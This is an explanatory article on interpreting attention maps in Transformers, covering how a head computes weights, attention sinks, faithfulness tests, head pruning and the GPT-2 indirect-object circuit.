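# Reading attention maps in multi-head, multi-layer Transformers: why it is hard, and what attention rollout and similar methods assume

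## What is an attention map, and how many does a Transformer make?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, by letting each position draw information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most of today's large language models descend from it. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes attention weights, which are shares between 0 and 1 that set how much the position takes from each of the others. An attention map is the table of these weights for one input.

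A Transformer computes a separate attention map for every attention unit in every layer, and no single map describes the whole computation. The maps take no extra computation to obtain, and they look like explanations. For example, if the largest weight in a verb's row is on its subject, the model may seem to have identified who did what. Vaswani and colleagues named easier interpretation as a possible side benefit of attention and printed examples in an appendix. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, the best known way to combine all the maps into one picture, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). To judge such a picture, readers need to know something about what a map includes and omits.

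### One head, step by step

Given the sentence "the cat slept", a Transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, one token per word). It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each vector has 512 entries and encodes the token's identity and its position in the sentence.

A head is one attention unit with three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by each matrix gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine the attention weight between them. The head copies the value vector.

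Suppose a head (an invented one, with small numbers) uses queries and keys of four entries. The query of "slept" is (0, 2, 1, 0). The keys are (1, 0, 0, 1) for "the", (0, 2, 0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 0, 2, 0) for "slept" itself. To fill the row for "slept", the head goes through these steps:

1. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The scores are 0 for "the", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "slept".
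2. It divides each score by the square root of the key length, here √4 = 2, which leaves 0, 2 and 1. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step into a region where gradients almost vanish and the model learns poorly.
3. It applies the softmax function: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total. The powers are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, the total is 11.11, and the attention weights come out at 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.
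4. It multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds the results. With value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sum is (0.33, 0.91).

If the queries of "the" and "cat" are (0, 0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 2), the same steps fill the other two rows, and the head's attention map is complete:

| Attention from ↓ to → | the | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
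| cat | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| slept | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Each row sums to 1 because the softmax divides every entry by its row's total. In general, *m* tokens give an *m* × *m* matrix in which each row is a distribution over all input positions (*Introduction to Transformers*, 2023). The columns need not sum to 1. Here "cat" receives 1.30 in total and "slept" only 0.61. Because the row total is fixed, each weight is relative to the others in its row, and a token's weights sum to 1 even when no position has anything useful for it.

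For all tokens at once, the four steps are softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values and d is the key length. The attention map is the softmax part, so it shows how a head divides its attention but not what the head copies. If the value vector of "cat" were all zeros, the table above would be the same, including the 0.67, but nothing from "cat" would reach "slept".

After each head computes its weighted sum, the layer concatenates the results from all its heads and multiplies them by a learned matrix, called the output projection. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. A head's contribution therefore depends on its attention weights, its value vectors and its slice of the matrix, but the attention map shows only the weights.

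### The rest of the layer

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer. Each head used queries, keys and values of 64 entries, so the eight together took about as much computation as one full-sized head. They used several heads because a single head gives each token only one weighted average, and a token may need different kinds of information from different places at the same time. Each head has its own matrices, so it also has its own map.

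The layer then adds the heads' combined output to the vector that came in. This addition, called the residual connection, passes on the entire old vector at "slept", but no attention map shows it. The 0.24 on the diagonal of the table is therefore only a small part of what the new vector retains from the old one.

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, follows attention and transforms the vector at each position separately. In the original design, it expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. It also has its own residual connection. Because the MLP never combines positions, information can move between tokens only through attention, which is the best argument for studying attention maps. However, the MLP can still change that information so much that it is no longer recognizable.

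A layer also contains normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. The original Transformer normalises after each residual addition, which rescales the old content along with the new. Many later models instead normalise the inputs to the attention part and the MLP, without rescaling the residual path.

Each layer's output is the input to the next layer, which has its own heads and computes new maps. The rows and columns of these maps are still labelled "the", "cat" and "slept", although by then each position also contains information from the others.

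### Encoders, decoders and pictures

In the table above, every token can attend to every other, including later ones in the sentence. Models that work this way are called encoders. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the most studied one, BERT, to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. BERT puts a special token, [CLS], at the front of every input and another, [SEP], between two sentences or at the end. Both take part in attention like ordinary words, so each has its own row and column in every map.

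To classify a text, for instance as a positive or negative review, BERT passes only the final vector at the [CLS] token to a classifier. Anyone who wants to explain such a decision will therefore look first at the [CLS] row, and Abnar and Zuidema measured their methods on it. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector becomes a useful summary only after the model has had further training on the task. Even then, it discards some useful context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues, who found such context in other tokens and in intermediate layers.

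Models that generate text are decoders. They predict each token from those before it, so they must not have access to what follows. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns its weight into exactly zero. With the mask on, the invented head gives:

| Attention from ↓ to → | the | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
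| cat | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| slept | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The rows still sum to 1, but over fewer tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is the same for every sentence and every head. A decoder doesn't need a [CLS] token because it predicts the next word from the last position, so the last row is the natural one to read.

The 2017 translation model had both an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder had an additional set of heads that attended to the encoder's output. Most later language models keep only the encoder or only the decoder.

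Image models need only a different way of making tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a word. A picture of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² tokens. A 512 by 512 picture with 16-pixel patches therefore gives 1,024 tokens, plus a class token that serves the same purpose as [CLS]. One map then has 1,025 rows and over a million weights. The class token's row contains a weight for each patch, and overlaying those weights on the picture as a 32 by 32 grid produces the familiar heat map.

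### Counting the maps

The number of maps for one input is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it makes 144 maps for a single sentence. The original translation model also makes 144, with 48 from self-attention in the encoder, 48 from causally masked self-attention in the decoder, and 48 from the decoder's attention to the encoder's output.

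Current models produce far more maps. GLM-5, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has 78 layers with 64 attention heads each, so it produces 4,992 maps. The layer count is given in NVIDIA's *GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 (MoE + DSA)* and matches the layers listed in the model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), excluding one further layer for predicting several tokens ahead. At the model's maximum input of about 200,000 tokens, each map would have about 41 billion cells.

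| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Maps per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Vision Transformer, largest version | 32 | 16 | 512 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 32 | 1,664 |
| GLM-5 | 78 | 64 | 4,992 |

Muse Glimmer is a smaller open-weight model from Meta. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes 32 query heads per layer that share 2 sets of keys and values. Each query head still computes its own weights, so each layer has 32 maps, for a total of 1,664. Three out of every four layers are local, meaning that a token can attend only within a window of 2,048 tokens. The 1,248 maps in these layers therefore give zero weight to anything further back, however relevant it is. GLM-5's maps contain zeros because it uses sparse attention, in which the model first selects a subset of the earlier tokens for each query and then applies the softmax only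 to those.

Some recent models have layers with no softmax map. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe linear attention, which stores the text so far in a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads. Such a layer keeps no separate entry for each past token, so it has no row of shares to read. Hybrid models mix these layers with ordinary ones. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 60 layers, of which only 15 use full softmax attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

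Tan and colleagues classify 17 of the 27 model releases from 2026 in their inventory as hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025. Their label also covers models that only mix local and global softmax layers, such as Muse Glimmer, so the share of releases with missing maps is smaller than 17 in 27. All eleven high-performing open-weight models they compared keep some layers that retrieve individual tokens. Current models still have attention maps, though in some of them the maps cover only a minority of the layers.

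### Convincing maps and correct ones

An attention map can be convincing and still misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output.

To show how much an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighting would be unrelated to what drove the model's predictions. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but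 unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

This mistake is easy to make with attention maps because people mostly judge them by eye. A head in which "slept" attends to "cat" looks right to anyone who knows English grammar, which makes its map plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, and that attention should be tested like any other method, even if it is considered interpretable by design. Because any explanation simplifies, they expect no method to be strictly faithful and prefer to measure how faithful each one is. They also point out that every heat map over words assumes each word contributes independently of the rest. A phrase like "not good" casts doubt on that assumption.

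A test of faithfulness needs a second list of scores for the same tokens, derived from the model's behaviour. Blank-out, a form of deletion test, replaces one input token at a time with a neutral one and measures how much the output changes. Input gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a very small change in a token's input vector. Rank correlation then compares the tokens' rankings in the two lists. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

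Abnar and Zuidema used all three on a model that had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the word that should matter is "key". For the invented head above, suppose that blanking out "the", "cat" and "slept" changed the model's output by 0.01, 0.30 and 0.45. The attention weights in the last row are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so they rank "cat" first where blank-out ranks "slept" first, and the rank correlation is 0.5. Blank-out and gradients only approximate what a model uses, so how much we can conclude from such a correlation depends on their accuracy as well as on the map.

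## What do individual heads attend to, and how much of it is not about language?

In "the cat slept", the verb's subject is also the word just before the verb. A head that links verbs to their subjects and a head that always attends one word back would give "slept" the same row, so you can't tell them apart from this map alone. In 2019 two research groups surveyed the 144 heads of BERT-base and found that much of what they attend to has nothing to do with grammar or meaning. The non-linguistic patterns are attention to tokens at a fixed offset, to delimiters and punctuation, to the first token, and to repeated tokens.

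### Neighbours, separators and punctuation

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Each segment contained two consecutive paragraphs and therefore two [SEP] tokens. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next token. Whatever the sentence is about, these heads' attention maps show a bright line beside the diagonal.

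In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token input, the two [SEP] tokens would get 1/64 of it, so they get more than thirty times an even share. Heads in the early layers attend more to [CLS], and those in the deepest layers attend more to periods and commas. Clark and colleagues suspect that these tokens attract attention because they are so frequent. [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and training never masks them, while periods and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

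Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, classified whole maps by their shape. They took copies of BERT-base with further training on seven language tasks, sorted about 400 maps by hand, and trained a small image classifier on those labels. The classifier then sorted the maps from up to 1,000 examples per task into five classes:

- vertical, with bright columns, mainly at [CLS] and [SEP];
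- diagonal, with attention to the previous or next token;
- vertical and diagonal mixed;
- block, where tokens attend within their own sentence in tasks with two sentences;
- heterogeneous, which covers everything else.

Kovaleva and colleagues expected grammar and meaning to show up mostly in the heterogeneous maps. These made up 32% of the maps on a paraphrase task and 61% on a duplicate-question task, with the other tasks in between. Both figures are upper bounds on the share of maps that capture grammar or meaning, because the heterogeneous class includes any map that doesn't fit the other four. The remaining 39% to 68% were stripes, diagonals or blocks. All these figures are rough, since the classifier scored 0.86 out of 1 on the hand-labelled maps.

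They had also expected some of the bright columns to mark nouns, verbs, pronouns or negation words. They checked each type, but the columns were almost exclusively at [CLS] and [SEP]. A few heads did attend more to nouns, direct objects or negations after the further training, but those weights were negligible compared with the weights on the separators.

### Heads that match grammar

Some heads do follow grammatical relations. To find them, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier that predicts, for every word, the other word with the largest attention weight, excluding [CLS] and [SEP]. They compared these predictions with newspaper sentences annotated for grammatical relations. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

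| Relation | Best head, % correct | Fixed offset, % correct | Best offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and its particle ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 | previous word |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | next word |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | two words back |
| Auxiliary and main verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | next word |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 | two words back |
| Noun and a noun that modifies it | 70.4 | 70.2 | next word |
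| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | next word |
| All relations, one head | 34.5 | 26.3 | next word |

High accuracy doesn't always mean a large gain over the baseline, which uses no linguistic information. The highest accuracy, 99.1% on particles, is only 8 points above the baseline, and on noun modifiers the best head gains 0.2 points. On direct objects, determiners and objects of prepositions, the best head gains more than 40 points. Of the fourteen relations that Clark and colleagues list, the margin is below 10 points on six, above 30 on seven, and 13 on the link between subject and verb. Clark and colleagues don't claim that individual heads capture sentence structure as a whole.

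Even a head with a clear grammatical function performs that function in only some rows of its attention map. In the tenth head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, but words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

To study relations of meaning, Kovaleva and colleagues used FrameNet, a database that marks which words fill roles such as buyer and seller. They kept 473 short sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart, which rules out heads that only attend to neighbours. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average weights of about 0.20 and 0.21 on the linked pairs. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both attend from "agitated" to "he". They report that these averages exceed the 99th percentile across heads, but so will one or two of any 144 values. They call the result limited evidence.

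Repeated tokens can also make a head's attention misleading. Clark and colleagues tested whether heads link expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. The best head picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a string-matching rule that picks the nearest mention with the same main word. For proper names the gap is only 73% against 67%, so a head that only attended to earlier copies of a word would appear to track people through a text. The gap is wider for other noun phrases (58% against 40%), which suggests that this head does more than match strings. A head that only matched strings would probably count as heterogeneous in the survey by Kovaleva and colleagues, because its bright cells change position from sentence to sentence. Their upper bound may therefore also include patterns that are not about language.

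### Attention sinks

Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. This could explain why half of BERT's attention goes to a separator. They measured how strongly BERT's training loss responds to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the loss responds very little to changes in that attention. They had also considered that [SEP] might collect a summary of the segment for other tokens to use. In that case, attention from [SEP] should spread over the whole segment, but over 90% of it goes to the two [SEP] tokens.

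Decoders show the same behaviour at the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" for a token that receives large weights whatever its meaning. A sink can be essential to the computation even if it carries no meaning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts Xiao and colleagues' finding that a model's performance collapses on long streams of text when the first few tokens are dropped from memory.

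The usual explanation is that each row of softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight. If it weighted all tokens equally, it would output the average of their value vectors. To add almost nothing, it needs to put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

The invented head from the previous section gave "the", "cat" and "slept" scores of 0, 2 and 1, whose exponentials add up to 11.11. If we add a start marker in front, with a score of 6 and a value vector of zeros, its exponential is *e*⁶, or about 403.4. The marker therefore gets 403.4 / 414.5, or about 0.97, of the row's attention. The three words share the remaining 0.03, and the head's output shrinks from (0.33, 0.91) to about (0.01, 0.02). The head now adds almost nothing for this row, and its map shows one bright cell at the marker.

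### How common sinks are, and what creates them

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the bright first column into a number. For each head they average the weights in the first column over all *T* rows:

α₁ = (A₁,₁ + A₂,₁ + … + A_T,₁) / T

A head has a sink if α₁ exceeds 0.3, and the model's score is the percentage of heads that pass. Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. α₁ also depends on sequence length, because under a causal mask the first row always contributes a full 1 to the average. The invented head's masked map gives (1.00 + 0.73 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.61, and the first row alone contributes 0.33, which is enough to pass. Gu and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

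| Model | Heads with a sink, natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks still appear when the input is gibberish, so they can't depend on what the text means. In three of the models, they disappear when the input is a single token repeated, because every position ends up with the same vector and nothing distinguishes the first. GPT2-XL adds a different learned vector to each position, which keeps the first one distinct.

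The first token gets high scores because of its key. A dot product equals the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key is shorter than the others, which on its own would lower its scores. But its angle to the queries of other tokens is small, and the large cosine more than makes up for the short length. The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so the head copies little from it despite the large weight.

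To test whether a sink needs any content, Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters from scratch. In one version, each head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, while 73% of heads had a sink on the new key. The model predicted text about as well as before. When the new key's value vector had a large fixed length instead, sinks moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that models use sinks to hold spare attention weight, and that a sink's value vector has to be close to zero.

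Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, asked how this helps a model. Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging over many layers makes the positions increasingly similar. In their account, sinks slow this down by keeping heads from mixing positions unnecessarily. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further without the start token. The comparison is imperfect, because the model normally has a start token and removing it may disturb the model in other ways.

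They also predicted that larger models would have stronger sinks, and found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. But Gu and colleagues had seen a clear trend with size in only one of the model families they compared.

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, for instance, attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example input, and the start token has the shortest. The head is therefore active in a few rows of the attention map and idle in the rest.

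In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the sink to a two-layer circuit that relies only on the structure of causal attention and needs no meaningful content. Models in which the sink formed earlier in training also performed better, which fits the view that sinks are useful.

A head with a sink can still be useful. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, set the outputs of apparently inactive heads to zero in 14 language models, choosing the heads afresh for each input. On average, they could zero just over 12% of heads and keep accuracy on a multiple-choice exam within 1% of the original. That is far below the share of heads with a sink in the table above, so most heads with a sink probably still contribute to the model's output. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token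 also missed more than 7% of the inactive ones on average, because a head can be inactive when it spreads its weight over several tokens with short value vectors. Selecting heads by the size of their output worked better.

### When the softmax changes

If the fixed row total causes sinks, removing it should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 without regard to the others. In their small models, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%. When they kept the sigmoid but rescaled each row to sum to 1, the share rose to 30%. At a billion parameters, the sigmoid without rescaling reduced it from 45% to 2.5%, at a small cost in prediction quality. (Without row totals the metric needs weights rescaled after the fact, so the comparison is approximate.)

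Gu and colleagues say that sinks stem "at least partially" from the softmax. Their caution seems right, because *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink that grows with depth in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model with no softmax attention.

Another remedy keeps the softmax and adds a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output. The gate can reduce that output without the head needing a sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023). In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues tried different gates in a 15-billion-parameter model and measured the average share of attention on the first token.

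| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each entry of a head's output, set by the current token | 4.8% |
| One number per head, set by the current token | 7.3% |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% |
| Set by the current token, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

In the last row, a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost unchanged, as one would expect if the sink serves to turn heads off. Earlier work had linked sinks to massive activations, which are a few enormous entries in the vector at the sink token. The gate on value vectors reduced the largest entries from about 1,050 to 125, yet the first token kept almost 30% of the attention, so massive activations are not necessary for a sink.

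Some designs instead add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which acts as a sink with no token and no value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary attention weights by the gate g = σ(log Σ exp(sₜ) − b), where σ is the sigmoid, the sₜ are the scores in the row and b is the learned term. With b = 6, the invented head's scores give g = 0.03, the same share that the start marker left for the other tokens.

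With the added term, the visible weights in each row of an attention map sum to less than 1, and the shortfall shows how much the head is switched off. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) points out that the weights still sum to 1 when the gate is on the output instead. A gated model's map may have no bright first column, but it doesn't show which rows matter and which ones the gate has shut off.

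### Sinks in pictures

Attention sinks also appear in Vision Transformers, even though image patches have no grammar and these models have no causal mask. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) examined three such models in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. The main sink was the class token in the early layers but moved to ordinary patches in deeper layers, so a heat map from those deeper layers can have a bright spot where the picture shows nothing of interest.

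They then separated two functions of sinks that look identical in an attention map. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting those vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final patch vectors. These are no-ops like the ones in language models. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Setting these value vectors to zero changed the result substantially. Replacing them with sink values from a different image changed it much less than replacing them with ordinary values, so these sinks broadcast largely the same information for every image.

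*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, by Darcet and colleagues, proposed registers as a remedy for image models. Registers are extra learned tokens that join the patches but correspond to no part of the image. Fesser and colleagues found that in DINOv2-G, a large Vision Transformer, registers absorb most of the sink attention and act as both no-op and broadcasting sinks. Moving the sinks off the image makes the heat map cleaner but doesn't remove them from the model. In a model trained with gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but gating had the unwelcome side effect of raising broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

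It is less clear whether sinks in language models also broadcast information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that combine images and text, cites work arguing that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. If so, some sinks would matter to the output, though still not because of the word or image patch at their position.

### Reading a bright column

A bright column in a map often marks a sink rather than an important word. The first clue is the column's position, because the first token, separators and punctuation marks are all likely sinks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add words such as "and" and "of" to the list. Changing the text is a better check. If the column stays bright at the same position when the words around it change completely, it carries little information about those words.

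Cleaning up a map by deleting the column and rescaling the rest of the row can also mislead. In the example with the start marker, "cat" has a weight of only 0.02. Without the marker's column, the row for "slept" rescales to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the head again seems to link the verb to its subject, although it copies almost nothing from "cat".

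## Why is one relation spread over many heads?

Clark and colleagues matched each grammatical relation with the head that tracks it best. Some head will always rank first, so the ranking can't show whether other heads do the same job or whether the top head also does something else. Experiments that remove heads or analyze their components show that several heads often share one function and that a single head often has several.

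### Removing heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested how many heads a trained model needs by setting one head's output to zero at a time and measuring performance again. They used an English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer, and a copy of BERT-base trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation model's encoder, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads, and in 4 of those 8 cases the translations improved.

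They then removed all but the best head in a layer. This did not significantly reduce BERT's accuracy for any layer, and one head was also enough in most layers of the translation model. The main exception was the last layer in which the decoder attends to the encoder's output. Reducing that layer to one head lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, by 13.6 points from 36.

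Many heads can be removed one at a time with little effect, but not all together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads across all layers at once, starting with those that seemed to matter least, performance fell sharply after about 20% of the heads were removed from the translation model and 40% from BERT. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of such experiments, that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot. So the model may still use what a head attends to even if removing that head alone has no effect.

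Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by letting the model adapt. They took a trained English–Russian translation model, put a gate on each head's output, and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Closing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on one dataset, and closing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles.

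When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder to 17 heads, it still had every function they had identified. After further pruning, some heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. A head's function therefore depends partly on which other heads the model has.

Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with as few heads as the pruned models, and these translated worse. With 26 of the original 144 heads across the encoder and decoder, the pruned model scored 28.90 and the one trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 29.6 for the full model. Extra heads seem to help a model learn, even if the trained model can do without many of them.

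### Which heads does a translation model need most?

Voita and colleagues found three roles among the important heads. Positional heads put their largest weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads track a relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, clearly better than a fixed offset does. The third role belongs to one head in the first layer, which attends to the rarest words in the sentence. Several heads tracked the same relation, and some heads tracked more than one relation.

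Voita and colleagues found positional heads to be among the most important, although Kadem and Zheng's review says they found them to be among the least. The positional heads largely coincide with the heads that rank highest under layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the parts that produced it. Positional and syntactic heads also lasted longest as heads were pruned. The review is closer to the paper on the rare-word head, which usually has no single large weight but still ranks first in its layer.

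The stripes beside the diagonal in many attention maps carry no information about meaning, but they may belong to the heads whose removal would most reduce the model's performance.

### Twenty-six heads for one name

The most detailed account of several heads performing one function comes from GPT-2 small, a decoder with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once, and the model scored it above the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged 3.56.

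To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence and on a version of it with three unrelated names. They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, let the change spread only along paths that bypass other heads, and measured how much the logit difference changed. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Layers (first = 1) | Attends from → to | Effect |
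|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 1, 4 | second "John" → first "John" | signals a repeated name |
| Previous token | 2 | 3, 5 | "went" → first "John" | records that "went" follows "John" |
| Induction | 4 | 6, 7 | second "John" → "went" | signals the repeat by another route |
| Subject inhibition | 4 | 8, 9 | last "to" → second "John" | turns name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 10, 11 | last "to" → "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
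| Negative name mover | 2 | 11, 12 | last "to" → "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 10, 11, 12 | last "to" → one or both names | mostly replace missing name movers |

The early heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The subject-inhibition heads move this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output. The bright cell at "Mary" shows only this last step, and the steps that lead to it appear in the maps of earlier layers, where the bright cells are at "John" and "went".

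If the model works by detecting the repeated name, a second "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" had no such effect.

### Backups and opponents

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of these had behaved much like name movers even before the removal, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and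 so encourages spare capacity, but they didn't test this.

The negative name movers are even easier to misread from attention maps, which don't show what a head writes. They attend to "Mary" just as name movers do, but their output lowers that name's score. Removing both negative heads from the isolated circuit raised the logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

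Even 26 heads reach only 87% of the full model's logit difference when averages replace all the other heads. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, comes within 0.1 of the full model, so a close match doesn't show which heads take part. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the logit differences that remain. The 26-head circuit passed this test when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly the whole original logit difference. Some heads outside the circuit must therefore be able to do part of the task.

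### Attention superposition

Individual heads also do more than one thing. One of the duplicate-token heads mostly attends to the current token in ordinary web text, but attends to an earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also copy words and handle acronyms. It also cites work by Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2.

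One possible explanation is attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model learns more attention functions than it has heads, so it packs several functions into each head and spreads single functions over several heads. The idea comes from research on neurons, which together can represent more features than there are neurons.

For example, suppose one head splits the attention of "slept" evenly between "the" and "cat", and a second head gives all of its attention to "the". Both copy the same kind of information, but the second writes it with the opposite sign and at half strength. The two contributions from "the" cancel, and the layer passes on information from "cat" alone. Neither head's attention map clearly shows this link between the verb and its subject.

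Superposition differs from redundancy, in which several heads can each do the whole job. The pruning results and the backup name movers are evidence of redundancy. Evidence for superposition has to show that a function exists only in a combination of heads, or is at least simpler to describe that way.

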